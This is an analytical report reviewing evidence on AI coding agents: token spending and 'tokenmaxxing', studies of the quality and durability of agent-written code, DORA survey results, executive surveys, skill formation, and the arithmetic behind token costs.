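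No study here has run that experiment with developers. The nearest one randomised the agent's limits. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) capped the tokens that two open models could use on program repairs, over 5,835 runs, and in some runs told the model about the cap. Telling the model never helped. But adding an unrelated sentence to the prompt raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points over a silent cap, so a study without that control could have mistaken the effect of adding any sentence for an effect of the budget message. An experiment on people would need similar care, because simply announcing a bigger budget may change how they work.

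### Tokenmaxxing

Without waiting for such evidence, some employers treated token use itself as a sign of productivity, a practice developers began calling tokenmaxxing in early 2026. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process the tokens. He said in March that a $500,000 engineer should consume at least $250,000 worth of tokens and that anything less would leave him "deeply alarmed". Spending $250,000 a year comes to about $20,800 a month, more than eight times what the 99th-percentile user in Jellyfish's data spent in May. Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets, and staff at Meta built a leaderboard of the company's biggest users.

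The best argument for the practice is that many developers need a push. Conaway (2026) wrote *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* for DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, whose survey found that about 30% of developers trust AI output little or not at all. A leaderboard gives them a low-stakes reason to experiment. It can also reveal colleagues with unusually good methods, who can then teach the others. The results at He's company lend this some support, since the gains there were still growing nine months after developers first used AI. For most users, tokens also cost little compared with salaries, so a period of wasteful experimenting may be worth the money.

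But token counts are easy to inflate. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Amazon employees had run the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a usage leaderboard, which has since closed. Amazon had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Meta's leaderboard had closed in April after press reports about it. Amazon's revised guidance in October told engineers to recognise when AI does not help (Osmonbekov, 2026), but usage figures still have a role at the company (Tilo, 2026).

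Conaway also writes that developers who fear for their jobs may use tokens for show, accept poor code without careful review, or keep their best prompts from colleagues who compete with them on the leaderboard. These claims rest largely on press reports and commentary, so it is unknown how common such behavior is.

Token spending would be a poor measure of output even if engineers reported it honestly. JetBrains set no spending target, yet its engineers spent very different amounts for similar output. Even if we generously assume that the link between tokens and commits is entirely causal, the JetBrains estimate suggests that doubling an engineer's tokens would bring only about 10% more commits.

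The ratio of cost to output, which Jellyfish and other vendors calculate, can worsen even when nobody changes how they work. Agarwal and colleagues found that weeks on a newly released model used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits. The ratio is also a poor way to identify the least efficient engineers. Of the 34 engineers with the highest tokens per commit in odd-numbered weeks, only 17 were still in that group in even-numbered weeks.

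Herbold tested the use of a standard budget per developer by simulating software teams in which agents and people write features, create bugs and fix them. Across 432 scenarios, the cheapest teams usually spent more on developers than on agents, and 61% of their agent spending went on finding bugs. Capable agents saved money, but weak ones often did not. The results depend on assumptions about what an undetected bug costs, but no single budget suited every project.

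Agarwal and colleagues recommend that companies record which task each agent session served, so they can compare the session's cost with what the task achieved. Conaway suggests looking at tokens by team, application or type of use instead of ranking individuals. Some companies have capped what each employee may spend. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens, so a cap would mainly affect them, but token counts can't show whether it would cut waste or useful work.

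## Does heavy use change the quality of the code?

Extra pull requests are less useful if their code breaks or is hard for the next developer to change. Researchers and companies check for these problems in several ways, and the results often disagree because each method detects a different kind of problem.

### What counts as quality

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | Bug reports, or later changes that fix a bug | Faults that nobody has noticed |
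| Reverts | Changes that undo an earlier change | Faults that someone patches instead |
| Churn | Code rewritten or deleted soon after it was added | The reason, which may be a change of plan |
| Survival | How long a line lasts before a later change touches it | Bad code that nobody dares to touch |
| Complexity | A score for how hard the code is to follow | Whether the code works |
| Static-analysis warnings | Suspect patterns that a program finds without running the code | Most errors of logic; some warnings are false alarms |
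| Security flaws | Known risky patterns, or outside packages with known holes | Flaws that no rule describes |

A fault can show up in some of these measures and not in others. Suppose the online shop releases the version of its discount fix that applies a member's discount twice. Static analysis would probably not flag it, and the complexity score would hardly change. A bug report depends on somebody noticing, and members who pay too little have no reason to complain. If an accountant spots the error months later, a developer rewrites the line. By then the line may be too old for the rewrite to count as churn, and the rewrite counts as a bug fix only if the developer describes it as one.

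*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of this research, found no standard way to assess the code. Researchers can also report the same measure as a total, per line, per pull request or per developer, and that choice can reverse the conclusion.

### What happened after projects adopted Cursor

Developers can store a file of instructions for Cursor alongside their code, and these files often show when a project adopted it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used them to find 806 open-source projects on GitHub that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. It matched these with 1,380 projects that showed no sign of Cursor but used the same main programming language and had been similarly active, then used a statistical model to estimate how each adopter would have developed without Cursor.

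| Outcome | Average change after adoption | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added | +28.6% | Yes |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |
| Complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

Adopters made about 55% more commits in the first month and 15% more in the second, and added three to five times as many lines in the first month. After the second month, there was no significant gain in commits or lines added, but warnings and complexity stayed high.

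The warning and complexity figures are totals for a whole project, which is what maintainers have to deal with, but they grow as the project grows. When He and colleagues used a second model to separate Cursor's effect from that of project size, they found no significant effect on warnings and about 9% more complexity. Most of the extra warnings therefore seem to come from having more code, while some of the extra complexity seems to come from how the code was written.

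In the second model, warnings and complexity also appeared to slow later work. However, complexity would have to increase roughly threefold, or warnings roughly fivefold, to cancel Cursor's boost to output. The adopters' increases were far smaller, so He and colleagues think many developers also became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. An instruction file shows that somebody tried the tool but not how long they kept using it.

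These results come from an early generation of tools. Cursor could edit several files at once by mid-2024, but its agent arrived only in November 2024 and became the default in February 2025. Many of the comparison projects probably used Copilot or ChatGPT, so the study measures what Cursor added to older assistants. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) summarises a later study of coding agents, which found about 18% more warnings and 39% higher complexity. Both increases appeared in projects new to AI and in those that already used assistants in their editors, so the problem was not limited to the first version of Cursor.

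### How long agent-written code lasts

If agents write disposable code, developers should soon be rewriting or deleting it. Researchers test this by tracking each line until it changes. They report a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly agent-written and human-written lines change. A ratio of 1.5 means that an agent-written line is 50% more likely to change than a human-written line of the same age.

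*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed the lines added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Overall, agent-written lines were changed at 1.11 times the rate of human-written lines (95% interval 0.85 to 1.45), so there was no clear difference in how long the code lasted. But bug fixes and other corrections changed agent-written lines at 1.49 times the human rate (1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones.

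Agent code also had more security problems. Xia and Miller ran a scanner on each change and found 1.14 times as many security warnings per line in agents' code as in people's, and 1.51 times as many of the most serious warnings. Scanners raise false alarms, but they should do so for people's code too.

Whole pull requests show a similar gap. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that in the first half of 2025, 3.7% of merged agent pull requests were repaired by a later pull request within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of such a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents (1.10 to 2.39).

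The size of the job mattered more. Within the same project, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a repair. The extra commits may not cause the repairs, since a difficult job needs more of both.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as a repair. Over the full study period, 22.9% of agents' pull requests were followed by a bug fix that touched at least one of the same files. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used human readers and a language model to check whether the fixes repaired the earlier changes, the figure fell to 4.5%.

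In *Will It Survive?* (2026), Rahman's group tested the idea that agent code is disposable and found that it lasted at least as long as human code. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways to measure how much the choice of method matters. They varied how they tracked lines, which files they included and how they calculated uncertainty. The code came from pull requests merged before August 2025, and they followed it until the end of that year.

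Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted significantly longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses and less time in only one. Code from Devin, which works more independently, did not differ significantly from human code in 40 of 44. Lines of code are not independent evidence, because one commit often changes hundreds of lines in the same project. When Rahman and colleagues treated them as independent, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of the 22 analyses that compared code across projects. When they accounted for the dependence, it did so in only three.

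A few large changes can also dominate the figures. One pull request contained 41.7% of all the lines Devin wrote. Third-party and machine-generated files distorted the figures for human code. They made up 34% of the lines people added, compared with under 4% for agents, and developers usually replace such files whole. Including them raised from 30% to 50% the share of human lines that later changed, which made human code look much less durable than it was.

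Rahman and colleagues reran Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data and could not confirm the extra bug fixing. The ratio was 0.68 when they identified bug fixes by keywords and 1.37 when they used language models, and neither differed significantly from 1. The 1.37 deserves more weight because the language models agreed with human readers much better than the keyword rules did, and it is close to Xia and Miller's 1.49. A modest excess of bug fixes in agent code therefore seems likely. It may be somewhat larger than these studies show, because some of the "human" code in them probably came from assistants that leave no mark.

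Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the faulty change also opened 70% of the confirmed repairs. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 88% of all later changes to agent code. Both can be true because most later changes are not repairs. A team that adopts agents still has to budget people's time for maintenance.

### When another developer has to change the code

Borg and colleagues tested maintainability more directly in *Echoes of AI* by giving one developer's code to another. In the first phase, volunteers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. Most participants across the two phases were professional developers.

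Participants who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, against 173 minutes for the rest. The 37-minute difference could easily be chance, since the 95% interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. Code quality, scored with a tool that looks for about 25 known problems, did not differ significantly either.

The experiment is good evidence against a large penalty but weak evidence against a small one. Borg and colleagues had hoped for 128 people in the second phase but got 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. An extra 38 minutes would be a slowdown of 22%, which most teams would care about. Nearly half the participants in the two phases took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

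The experiment took place in late 2024, mostly with Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and nobody handed the whole task to an agent. It covered one feature and one later change, while the Cursor study tracked problems that built up over months. Both results can be true, because code that is easy to extend once may still become hard to manage when a project has far more of it.

### How vendors get large percentages

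Companies that sell tools for reviewing or measuring code have published much more alarming figures. One of them, GitClear, tracked 153 million changed lines from 2021 to 2024. According to *Vibe Coding*, GitClear found that duplication rose about fourfold, churn nearly doubled, and the share of changes that tidied up existing code fell from 25% to below 10%.

GitClear compared earlier years with later ones, so its result includes the effects of anything else that changed in software development over that time. The trend fits the idea that assistants make it easier to write new code than to reuse old code. But He et al. compared adopters with similar projects over the same months and found no significant rise in duplication.

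*Vibe Coding* also cites CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. CodeRabbit examined 470 open-source pull requests and found an average of 10.83 issues in those co-written with AI, 1.7 times the 6.45 in the others. Longer pull requests have more room for issues, and the typical pull request at the company that aimed to double its output also became about 1.7 times as long. If CodeRabbit's AI-assisted pull requests were longer by the same factor, both groups would have about the same number of issues per line.

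Faros AI's *Tokenmaxxing* (2026) draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reported 54% more bugs per developer and an 861% increase in code churn under high AI adoption. In its article, the company gives no starting value for churn and does not say which teams or periods it compared.

An increase of 861% means that churn became 9.61 times as high. Faros AI defines churn as the lines deleted in a quarter divided by the lines added. After such an increase, any team that had been deleting more than about 10 lines for every 100 it added would now be deleting more than it adds, and its codebase would be shrinking. So the percentage is so large either because teams had been deleting very little or because some of them removed large amounts of code. Neither is necessarily bad, since deleting old code is often good maintenance.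 This definition also counts lines of any age, so the figure cannot be compared with studies of recently written code.

The meaning of the 54% rise in bugs also depends on the denominator. Faros AI reported that developers completed 34% more tasks and 210% more tasks that involved code. If all three figures are per developer, bugs per task rose by 15% (1.54 / 1.34), but bugs per coding task fell by about half (1.54 / 3.10). The rise could mean worse code, or more code of the same or better quality, but either way developers have more bugs to deal with.

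Entelligence's *Token Maxxing Is Making Engineering Teams Slower* (2026) gives enough detail to show how a small base produces a large percentage. Entelligence, which sells code review and monitoring, counted pull requests across 2,444 organisations between February and May 2026.

| | First week | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 2,525 | 6,654 (last week) | 2.6 times |
| Reverted pull requests | 10 | 37 (peak) | 3.7 times |
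| Reverts per 1,000 pull requests | 4.0 | 5.6 | 1.4 times |

Entelligence concluded that failures were growing faster than output. But the first week had only ten reverts, and a count that small varies a lot by chance. With 14 reverts in that week, the two growth rates would have been the same. Entelligence also measured the growth in reverts up to the worst week, but the growth in pull requests up to the last week. The reported increase is less than two reverts per 1,000 pull requests. Entelligence acknowledged that it had no data from before these organisations used AI.

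The same report warns that developers at the median organisation discard 25% of new code within a week, but that is below the 27% industry benchmark it cites.

### Does the harm grow with use?

A team that uses agents heavily can end up with more faults because it merges more code at the same fault rate, or because the rate itself rises with use. Suppose people write 100 pull requests a month and 2.3 of them need a repair, as in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data. If the team moves to agents and merges 200 pull requests a month, each with a 3.7% chance of needing a repair, it will have 7.4 repairs a month, about three times as many. The higher volume doubles the number of repairs, and the switch to agents multiplies it by about 1.6. If heavier use also made the code worse, for example because tired reviewers miss more, the rate would rise above 3.7%.

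Xia and Miller come closest to measuring this. They compared the share of each project's code that agents had written by the end of each month with the share of the next month's commits that were corrections. A ten-percentage-point higher share of agent code went with 8% higher odds that a commit was a correction. For a project where 20% of commits are corrections, that would mean an increase to about 21.3%. Corrections made by people rose by a similar amount, so the increase didn't come only from agents fixing their own code. Xia and Miller accounted for lasting differences between projects, but agents' share of the code mostly rises over time, so some of the pattern could come from projects ageing.

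In another of their analyses, by contrast, the maintenance that agent-written lines needed relative to human lines was not significantly higher where agents made a larger share of the changes (estimate 0.73, interval 0.40 to 1.34). The interval is wide enough to allow for some harm, but the result does not support the idea that agent-written lines get worse as a project uses agents more.

He and colleagues found stronger effects on warnings and complexity in projects where the people who edited Cursor's instruction file had made at least 80% of the commits, and also in months when someone updated that file. Both are signs of sustained use, but neither measures how much anyone used Cursor. The gain in output also lasted longer in the months with updates, so the extra warnings may again come partly from extra code.

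In *Echoes of AI*, the two people who added the most code with AI also received the highest quality scores. One of them added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a borrowed library, to complete a task for which nobody without AI added more than 660. Two people are too few to establish a trend, but their results show that heavy use can produce a large amount of tidy code that someone else must then maintain.

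None of these studies links the tokens or days a developer spends with an agent to later defects in that developer's code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues had data on days of use at Microsoft, but they compared it with merged pull requests, not defects. Faros AI reports on "high adoption" without showing whether moderate adoption does less harm. The token-budget experiment described earlier could separate the two explanations if the employer also counted confirmed repairs per pull request in each group for several months after merging.

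### What review and tests change

Xia and Miller found that each additional ten percentage points in the share of pull requests merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance of lines written by agents, relative to lines written by people. The six project characteristics they examined together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Their estimate for testing was too uncertain to show whether it helped.

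Agents' code also tends to get less review. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the share of pull requests with a human review was typically 8.1 percentage points lower when the researchers detected AI use. Automated review can fill part of the gap, but only if developers act on it. Entelligence found that developers acted on 23% of comments from bots and merged 53% of the pull requests that its tool had flagged as high-risk. Some of those flags were probably false alarms that developers were right to ignore.

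Static analysis is easy to run before a merge, and many teams could use it more. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used it to compare projects before and after merging agents' bug fixes and found that 13.2% of Codex's fixes had introduced at least one new issue. Without the rate for similar fixes by people, that figure is a poor guide to Codex's quality, but the same analysis could have flagged those issues before the merge. Catching the shop's double discount would still take a test or an attentive reviewer.

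Teams can also write down their conventions for the agent. *A Few Pages of Markdown* reports that code quality fell less after teams adopted agents if they kept such instruction files with the code. Teams that write these files may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

Because reverts leave out unnoticed and patched faults, weaker review does not necessarily produce more of them. Consider 1,000 proposed changes, 40 of them faulty:

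| | Careful review | Thin review with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught before merging | 20 | 10 |
| Faults merged | 20 | 30 |
| Faults noticed within a month | 10 | 15 |
| Noticed faults that someone patches | 5 | 10 |
| Reverts | 5 | 5 |

In this invented case, thin review lets through 50% more faults, and the number of unnoticed faults rises from 10 to 15. The number of reverts stays the same because developers have an agent patch a faulty change in minutes instead of undoing it. This could have happened at the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, where human review thinned and reverts stayed flat, although fixes after merging stayed flat too.

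## Do organisations get better results?

Merged pull requests and repair rates describe a team's work, but they can't show whether its employer is better off.

### Where a gain gets lost

Suppose the online shop used to release 12 new features a year, and four of them raised revenue. One in three is a realistic share, and DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) uses it too, citing research on online experiments. With an agent, the developers write 24 features a year, but only 18 get through review, testing and release. The team was already building its best ideas, so only one of the six extra features raises revenue. Coding output has doubled, but releases have risen by 50% and the number of features that raise revenue by 25%, from four to five.

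A better agent would recover little of what the organisation lost, because the losses happen after the code is written, when it may wait for a reviewer, a security check or a fixed release date. Develocity's *A Model of the AI-Native SDLC* (software development lifecycle) argues that once checking and release keep pace with coding, the bottleneck moves to deciding what to build. Develocity sells tools for building and testing software, so it has an interest in the emphasis on checking and release, but the shift in the bottleneck follows from the share-of-work formula.

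Data from companies that sell engineering measurement tools are consistent with this. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reported that developers using AI completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, while their organisations' delivery figures stayed flat. Jellyfish's *The State of AI in Software Engineering Report* (2026), which covers 670 companies, found that faster coding was not leading to faster delivery. In DX's *AI in engineering* (2026), AI had written more than half of merged code, but higher spending on AI had not brought a comparable rise in innovation. All three vendors could benefit from these findings, because companies that can't tell what their AI spending achieves may be more likely to buy measurement tools. But Demirer and colleagues, who don't sell such tools, found the same pattern on GitHub, where agents increased lines of code far more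 than releases.

The vendors disagree about whether developers' time savings are growing or shrinking. According to DX, the savings that developers report grow every quarter. Atlassian, which makes software for planning and tracking work, found in its own survey that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026 (InfoQ, *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell*, 2026). Some developers may now compare AI with last year's AI instead of with working by hand, which could explain part of the drop. Both surveys rely on developers' own estimates, so neither can establish whether actual savings are growing.

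### What DORA found

Google's DORA programme asks about whole organisations as well as individuals. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals that summer and interviews with 78 more people over the preceding year. Of those surveyed, 90% used AI at work but 61% never used an agent mode, so the results mostly describe chat and autocomplete.

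DORA scored each person's AI adoption by how much they said they relied on AI, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it to solve problems. It then compared people with similar traits, workplaces and processes but different scores. Delivery speed, which DORA calls throughput, covers how often a team releases and how quickly a finished change reaches users. Instability covers how many releases cause a failure or need an unplanned bug fix.

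| Outcome | People with higher AI adoption, 2024 | People with higher AI adoption, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual effectiveness | Better | Better |
| Code quality | Better | Better |
| Team performance | Better | Better |
| Organisational performance | Better | Better |
| Time spent on valuable work | Less | More |
| Delivery speed | Slower | Faster |
| Product performance | No difference | Better |
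| Instability | More | More |

Burnout and friction at work were about the same at every level of AI adoption in 2025. DORA suggests that managers respond to faster coding by expecting more. One interviewee described shorter deadlines and stakeholders who wanted more work done. Friction may also have moved from typing code to checking it.

All the effects were small. DORA plots them on a scale that ends at 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average respondent from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. AI adoption had its largest effect on individual effectiveness and its second largest on instability. DORA found no sign that instability did less damage where AI adoption was higher. It tested this because some developers argue that failures matter less if AI also helps fix them quickly.

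DORA describes its results as "principled comparisons" because a survey taken at one moment can't show what caused what. Successful companies may have more time and money for AI. Each respondent also supplied both the adoption score and the outcome compared with it. Someone who likes AI will probably trust it, which raises their adoption score, and may also rate their own work more highly. Even organisational performance is the respondent's impression of things like profit and market share.

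That bias should make AI look good, so it can't easily explain why heavier adopters reported more failures. The link with instability is therefore harder to dismiss than the links with better performance. But it might not be causal, because teams under deadline pressure may both use more AI and break more releases.

*Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) calls AI an amplifier of whatever a team already has. Teams that could release their own part of a system without waiting for others gained from AI, while teams whose systems were tightly bound together gained little or nothing. The project at Itaú Unibanco is a partial exception, since it finished early despite long waits for approvals.

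### A 39% return that nobody measured

As of July 2026, DORA's latest listed report was its guide to return on investment. In the guide's worked example, a company with 500 technical staff, each costing $176,000 a year, earns a 39% return on AI in the first year. The inputs are illustrative, and DORA calls the result a high-uncertainty estimate.

| Item in the example | First-year amount |
|---|---|
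| Staff time saved | $11.0 million |
| Revenue from six extra features | $1.0 million |
| Cost of extra downtime | -$0.3 million |
| **Total value** | **$11.6 million** |
| Tools, infrastructure and training | $5.1 million |
| Output lost while staff adapt (15% for three months) | $3.3 million |
| **Total cost** | **$8.4 million** |

Nearly all the value is staff time. The $11 million is 12.5% of an $88 million payroll, and DORA counts it in full because the company can avoid hiring people to do the same work. If the company would never have hired them, the saved time is worth only what the developers do with it. Even with the time counted in full, the company would only break even if the time saved fell from 12.5% to just under 9%.

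The example also allows only $330 a year per person for licences and tokens. The company that set out to double its pull requests was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code alone by April 2026. At that rate the example's costs would rise by about $5 million, and the 39% return would become a loss of about 13%, unless the heavier use also saved more time.

### What executives report

Two large surveys in early 2026 asked executives what AI had done for their companies. Both cover all kinds of AI, not just coding tools.

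*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

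Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives, mostly chief financial officers of American companies, in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. On average, they credited AI with a 1.8% rise in labour productivity in 2025 and expected 3.0% for 2026, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*. Planned AI investment for 2026 was very uneven, with a median of $35,000 per firm and a mean of $8.3 million.

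The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. The average gain can be well above zero even when most firms report none, if a few report large ones. The researchers also asked different questions of different samples. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the team behind the second survey describes asking executives directly as a strength, because ordinary company figures also reflect many other events. But an executive who credits AI with a 1.8% gain has to estimate how the same year would have gone without it, and the developers in METR's first trial were badly wrong when they made a similar estimate about tasks they had just finished.

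Vendors report much happier customers. DORA cites Google Cloud research in which 78% of executives saw a return on at least one use of generative AI. That is a low bar, because a company can profit from one use without any visible change in its overall productivity.

A large gain among developers would also be hard to detect in surveys of whole companies. If developers account for 5% of a company's payroll and become 25% more productive, while everyone else works as before, the company's productivity rises by about 1.25%. An executive could easily miss that or credit it to a good year. These surveys neither confirm nor rule out gains of the size that Microsoft found among users of command-line agents, but they make it unlikely that AI had transformed the typical company by early 2026.

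### Uber, and the missing link to features

Uber should be one of the easier places to see a result, because it encouraged its engineers to use agents as much as possible, ranked them on leaderboards, and used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months. When its president, Andrew Macdonald, was asked on a podcast in May what the company had gained, he said, "That link is not there yet" (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). He said Uber might be shipping more, but that it was very hard to connect usage statistics to a claim such as 25% more useful features for customers.

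This suggests a measurement problem more than a failure. A company can count tokens and pull requests automatically, but somebody has to decide which features are useful, and nobody knows how many of those Uber would have released without agents. Still, Macdonald had good reason to announce a clear gain if the company could see one.

By August Uber had changed its approach. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said that four times as many employees were using the most advanced AI tools and that the cost per token had fallen, partly because engineers could now see what their usage cost. Rogelberg notes that Naga did not say whether Uber's total use had risen or fallen. A lower cost per token makes the experiment cheaper, but it doesn't establish the link that Macdonald found missing.

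Salesforce has tried to measure results more directly by counting "agentic work units", pieces of work that its agents complete, according to Conaway. This is a better measure than tokens, but like a count of pull requests, it can include work that no customer needs.

### What developers learn, and what the team knows

A company's future results depend partly on what its developers learn now. If an agent writes code that nobody studies, the company gets a working feature but has fewer people who can repair or extend it.

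The most direct test is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial from Anthropic that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published in January 2026. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete short tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. A random group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

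The gap was widest on questions about debugging, a skill people need to supervise an agent. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who used it to understand the code averaged 65% or more. These subgroups were very small and people chose their own approach, so the difference may reflect differences between the people rather than their approach. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it is unclear whether the gap would last.

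Studies outside the workplace suggest the same thing. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse in the last round, although people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed signs of replacing practice with AI tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to the rosters of elite contests, who may have been using AI to practise more.

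None of this shows that companies are losing skill at scale. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that this is hard to find out because experiments can measure learning only in small groups, while company records cover everybody but show only the work people produce. For example, a junior developer who understands a change can submit the same pull request as one who merely accepted it.

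Teams also learn about each other's code by reviewing it, but at the company that doubled its pull requests, people had stopped reviewing about a third of them. The harm may take years to appear. The engineer who did four people's work at Itaú Unibanco could do so because of four years' experience with the bank's systems, and a bank that lets agents do all the junior work may have trouble training another engineer like that.

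There is some evidence of learning in the other direction. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and some wrote down standards and unwritten knowledge so that agents could use them. Those notes stay when a developer leaves, which helps an organisation whose rules exist only in people's heads. However, the survey relies on the developers' own accounts, and nobody tested what they had learned.

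### Will the returns come later?

Choudhuri compares measuring AI by developers' speed to judging electricity by how much faster it ran a steam-era factory. The economic historian Paul David made the classic version of this argument in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Steam-powered factories drove their machines from one engine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, and gained little. The large gains came about four decades after the first power stations opened, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

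By this argument, software companies have put a faster motor into an old factory, and would have to rebuild review, testing, release and planning around agents before seeing much benefit. DORA expects most companies to go through a J-curve, a temporary fall in productivity followed by growth, while staff learn the tools and check more code. The argument is plausible because the shop's losses all happened at stages it had not changed. It also fits DORA's survey, in which heavier adopters went from slower to faster delivery within a year.

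This argument can be used to excuse any result. If output rises, the company has come through the dip, and if output falls, it is still in the dip and should keep paying. DORA writes that the depth and length of the curve are unpredictable, and it treats the extra instability as temporary. But instability was higher among heavier adopters in both 2024 and 2025, and no survey has yet shown it falling. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that it was no surprise for speed to improve before stability. He may be right, but his statement would also be consistent with instability rising for five more years.

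The comparison with electricity also makes agents look more promising, because people remember the technologies that eventually proved useful. Many companies have reorganised around tools that never did. Agents change every few months, so a company may have to adapt again before it has recovered the cost of adapting the first time.

A company can make the argument testable by writing down beforehand how long the dip should last, which measures should then improve and by how much, and at what point the company will stop. It could also reorganise review and release in some teams first and compare them with the rest. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, whom Rogelberg cites, says AI's productivity gains are still years away, a claim nobody can check for years. The finance executives' forecast of a 3.0% gain in 2026 can be checked sooner, because a repeat of their survey this winter could show whether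 they think they got it.

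## Why do large tasks use so many tokens?

Long jobs cost far more than short ones because the harness resends the whole prompt at every step, and the prompt grows as the agent works. An agent that works ten times as long therefore reads much more than ten times as many tokens. The cost also depends on the kind of token, because vendors charge up to 200 times as much for one kind as for another.

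### Four prices for a token

Output tokens cost the most because a model writes them one at a time. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains that a 200-token reply takes 200 runs of the model, which is why output costs roughly five times as much as input.

Input tokens have three prices because of prompt caching. When a request begins with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the server can reuse its earlier work on them. Tokens the server processes and stores for reuse are cache writes, tokens it reuses are cache reads, and tokens it processes without storing are fresh input.

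The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens for two Anthropic models. The prices for Opus 5.5 come from the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Pricing*, and those for the more capable Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic's November document *Claude Fable 5.2*. The cache-write price for Fable 5.2 is an estimate based on Anthropic's usual markup of 25% over fresh input.

| Kind of token | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
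|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $4.00 | $8.00 |
| Cache write (kept for five minutes) | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| Cache read | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Output | $20.00 | $40.00 |

In a sample session in Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, an older model, Sonnet 4.6, read 940,000 tokens from the cache, wrote 50,000 to it, processed 1,200 other input tokens and produced 5,300 output tokens, for $0.55. Cache reads made up 94% of the tokens but only about half of the cost, while output made up 0.5% of the tokens and 14% of the cost.

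### Ten times the steps, 46 times the reading

Suppose an agent starts with 40,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code, and each step adds 5,000 tokens of model output and tool results. The agent rereads everything accumulated so far at each step, so it reads 40,000 tokens at the first step, 45,000 at the second and 85,000 at the tenth, for a total of 625,000 over ten steps. At the hundredth step it reads 535,000 tokens, which brings the total to 28.75 million, or 46 times the total for ten steps.

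To get the general formula, let *b* be the starting context, *a* the tokens added per step and *n* the number of steps. Step *t* reads *b* + (*t* − 1)*a* tokens, and adding up all the steps gives:

total tokens read = *nb* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

The tokens spent rereading the starting context grow in proportion to the number of steps, while those spent rereading material added during the run grow roughly with the square of that number. Over ten steps, the starting context accounts for 400,000 of the 625,000 tokens read. Over a hundred steps, the added material accounts for 86% of the tokens read, and doubling the length of a run that long nearly quadruples the total.

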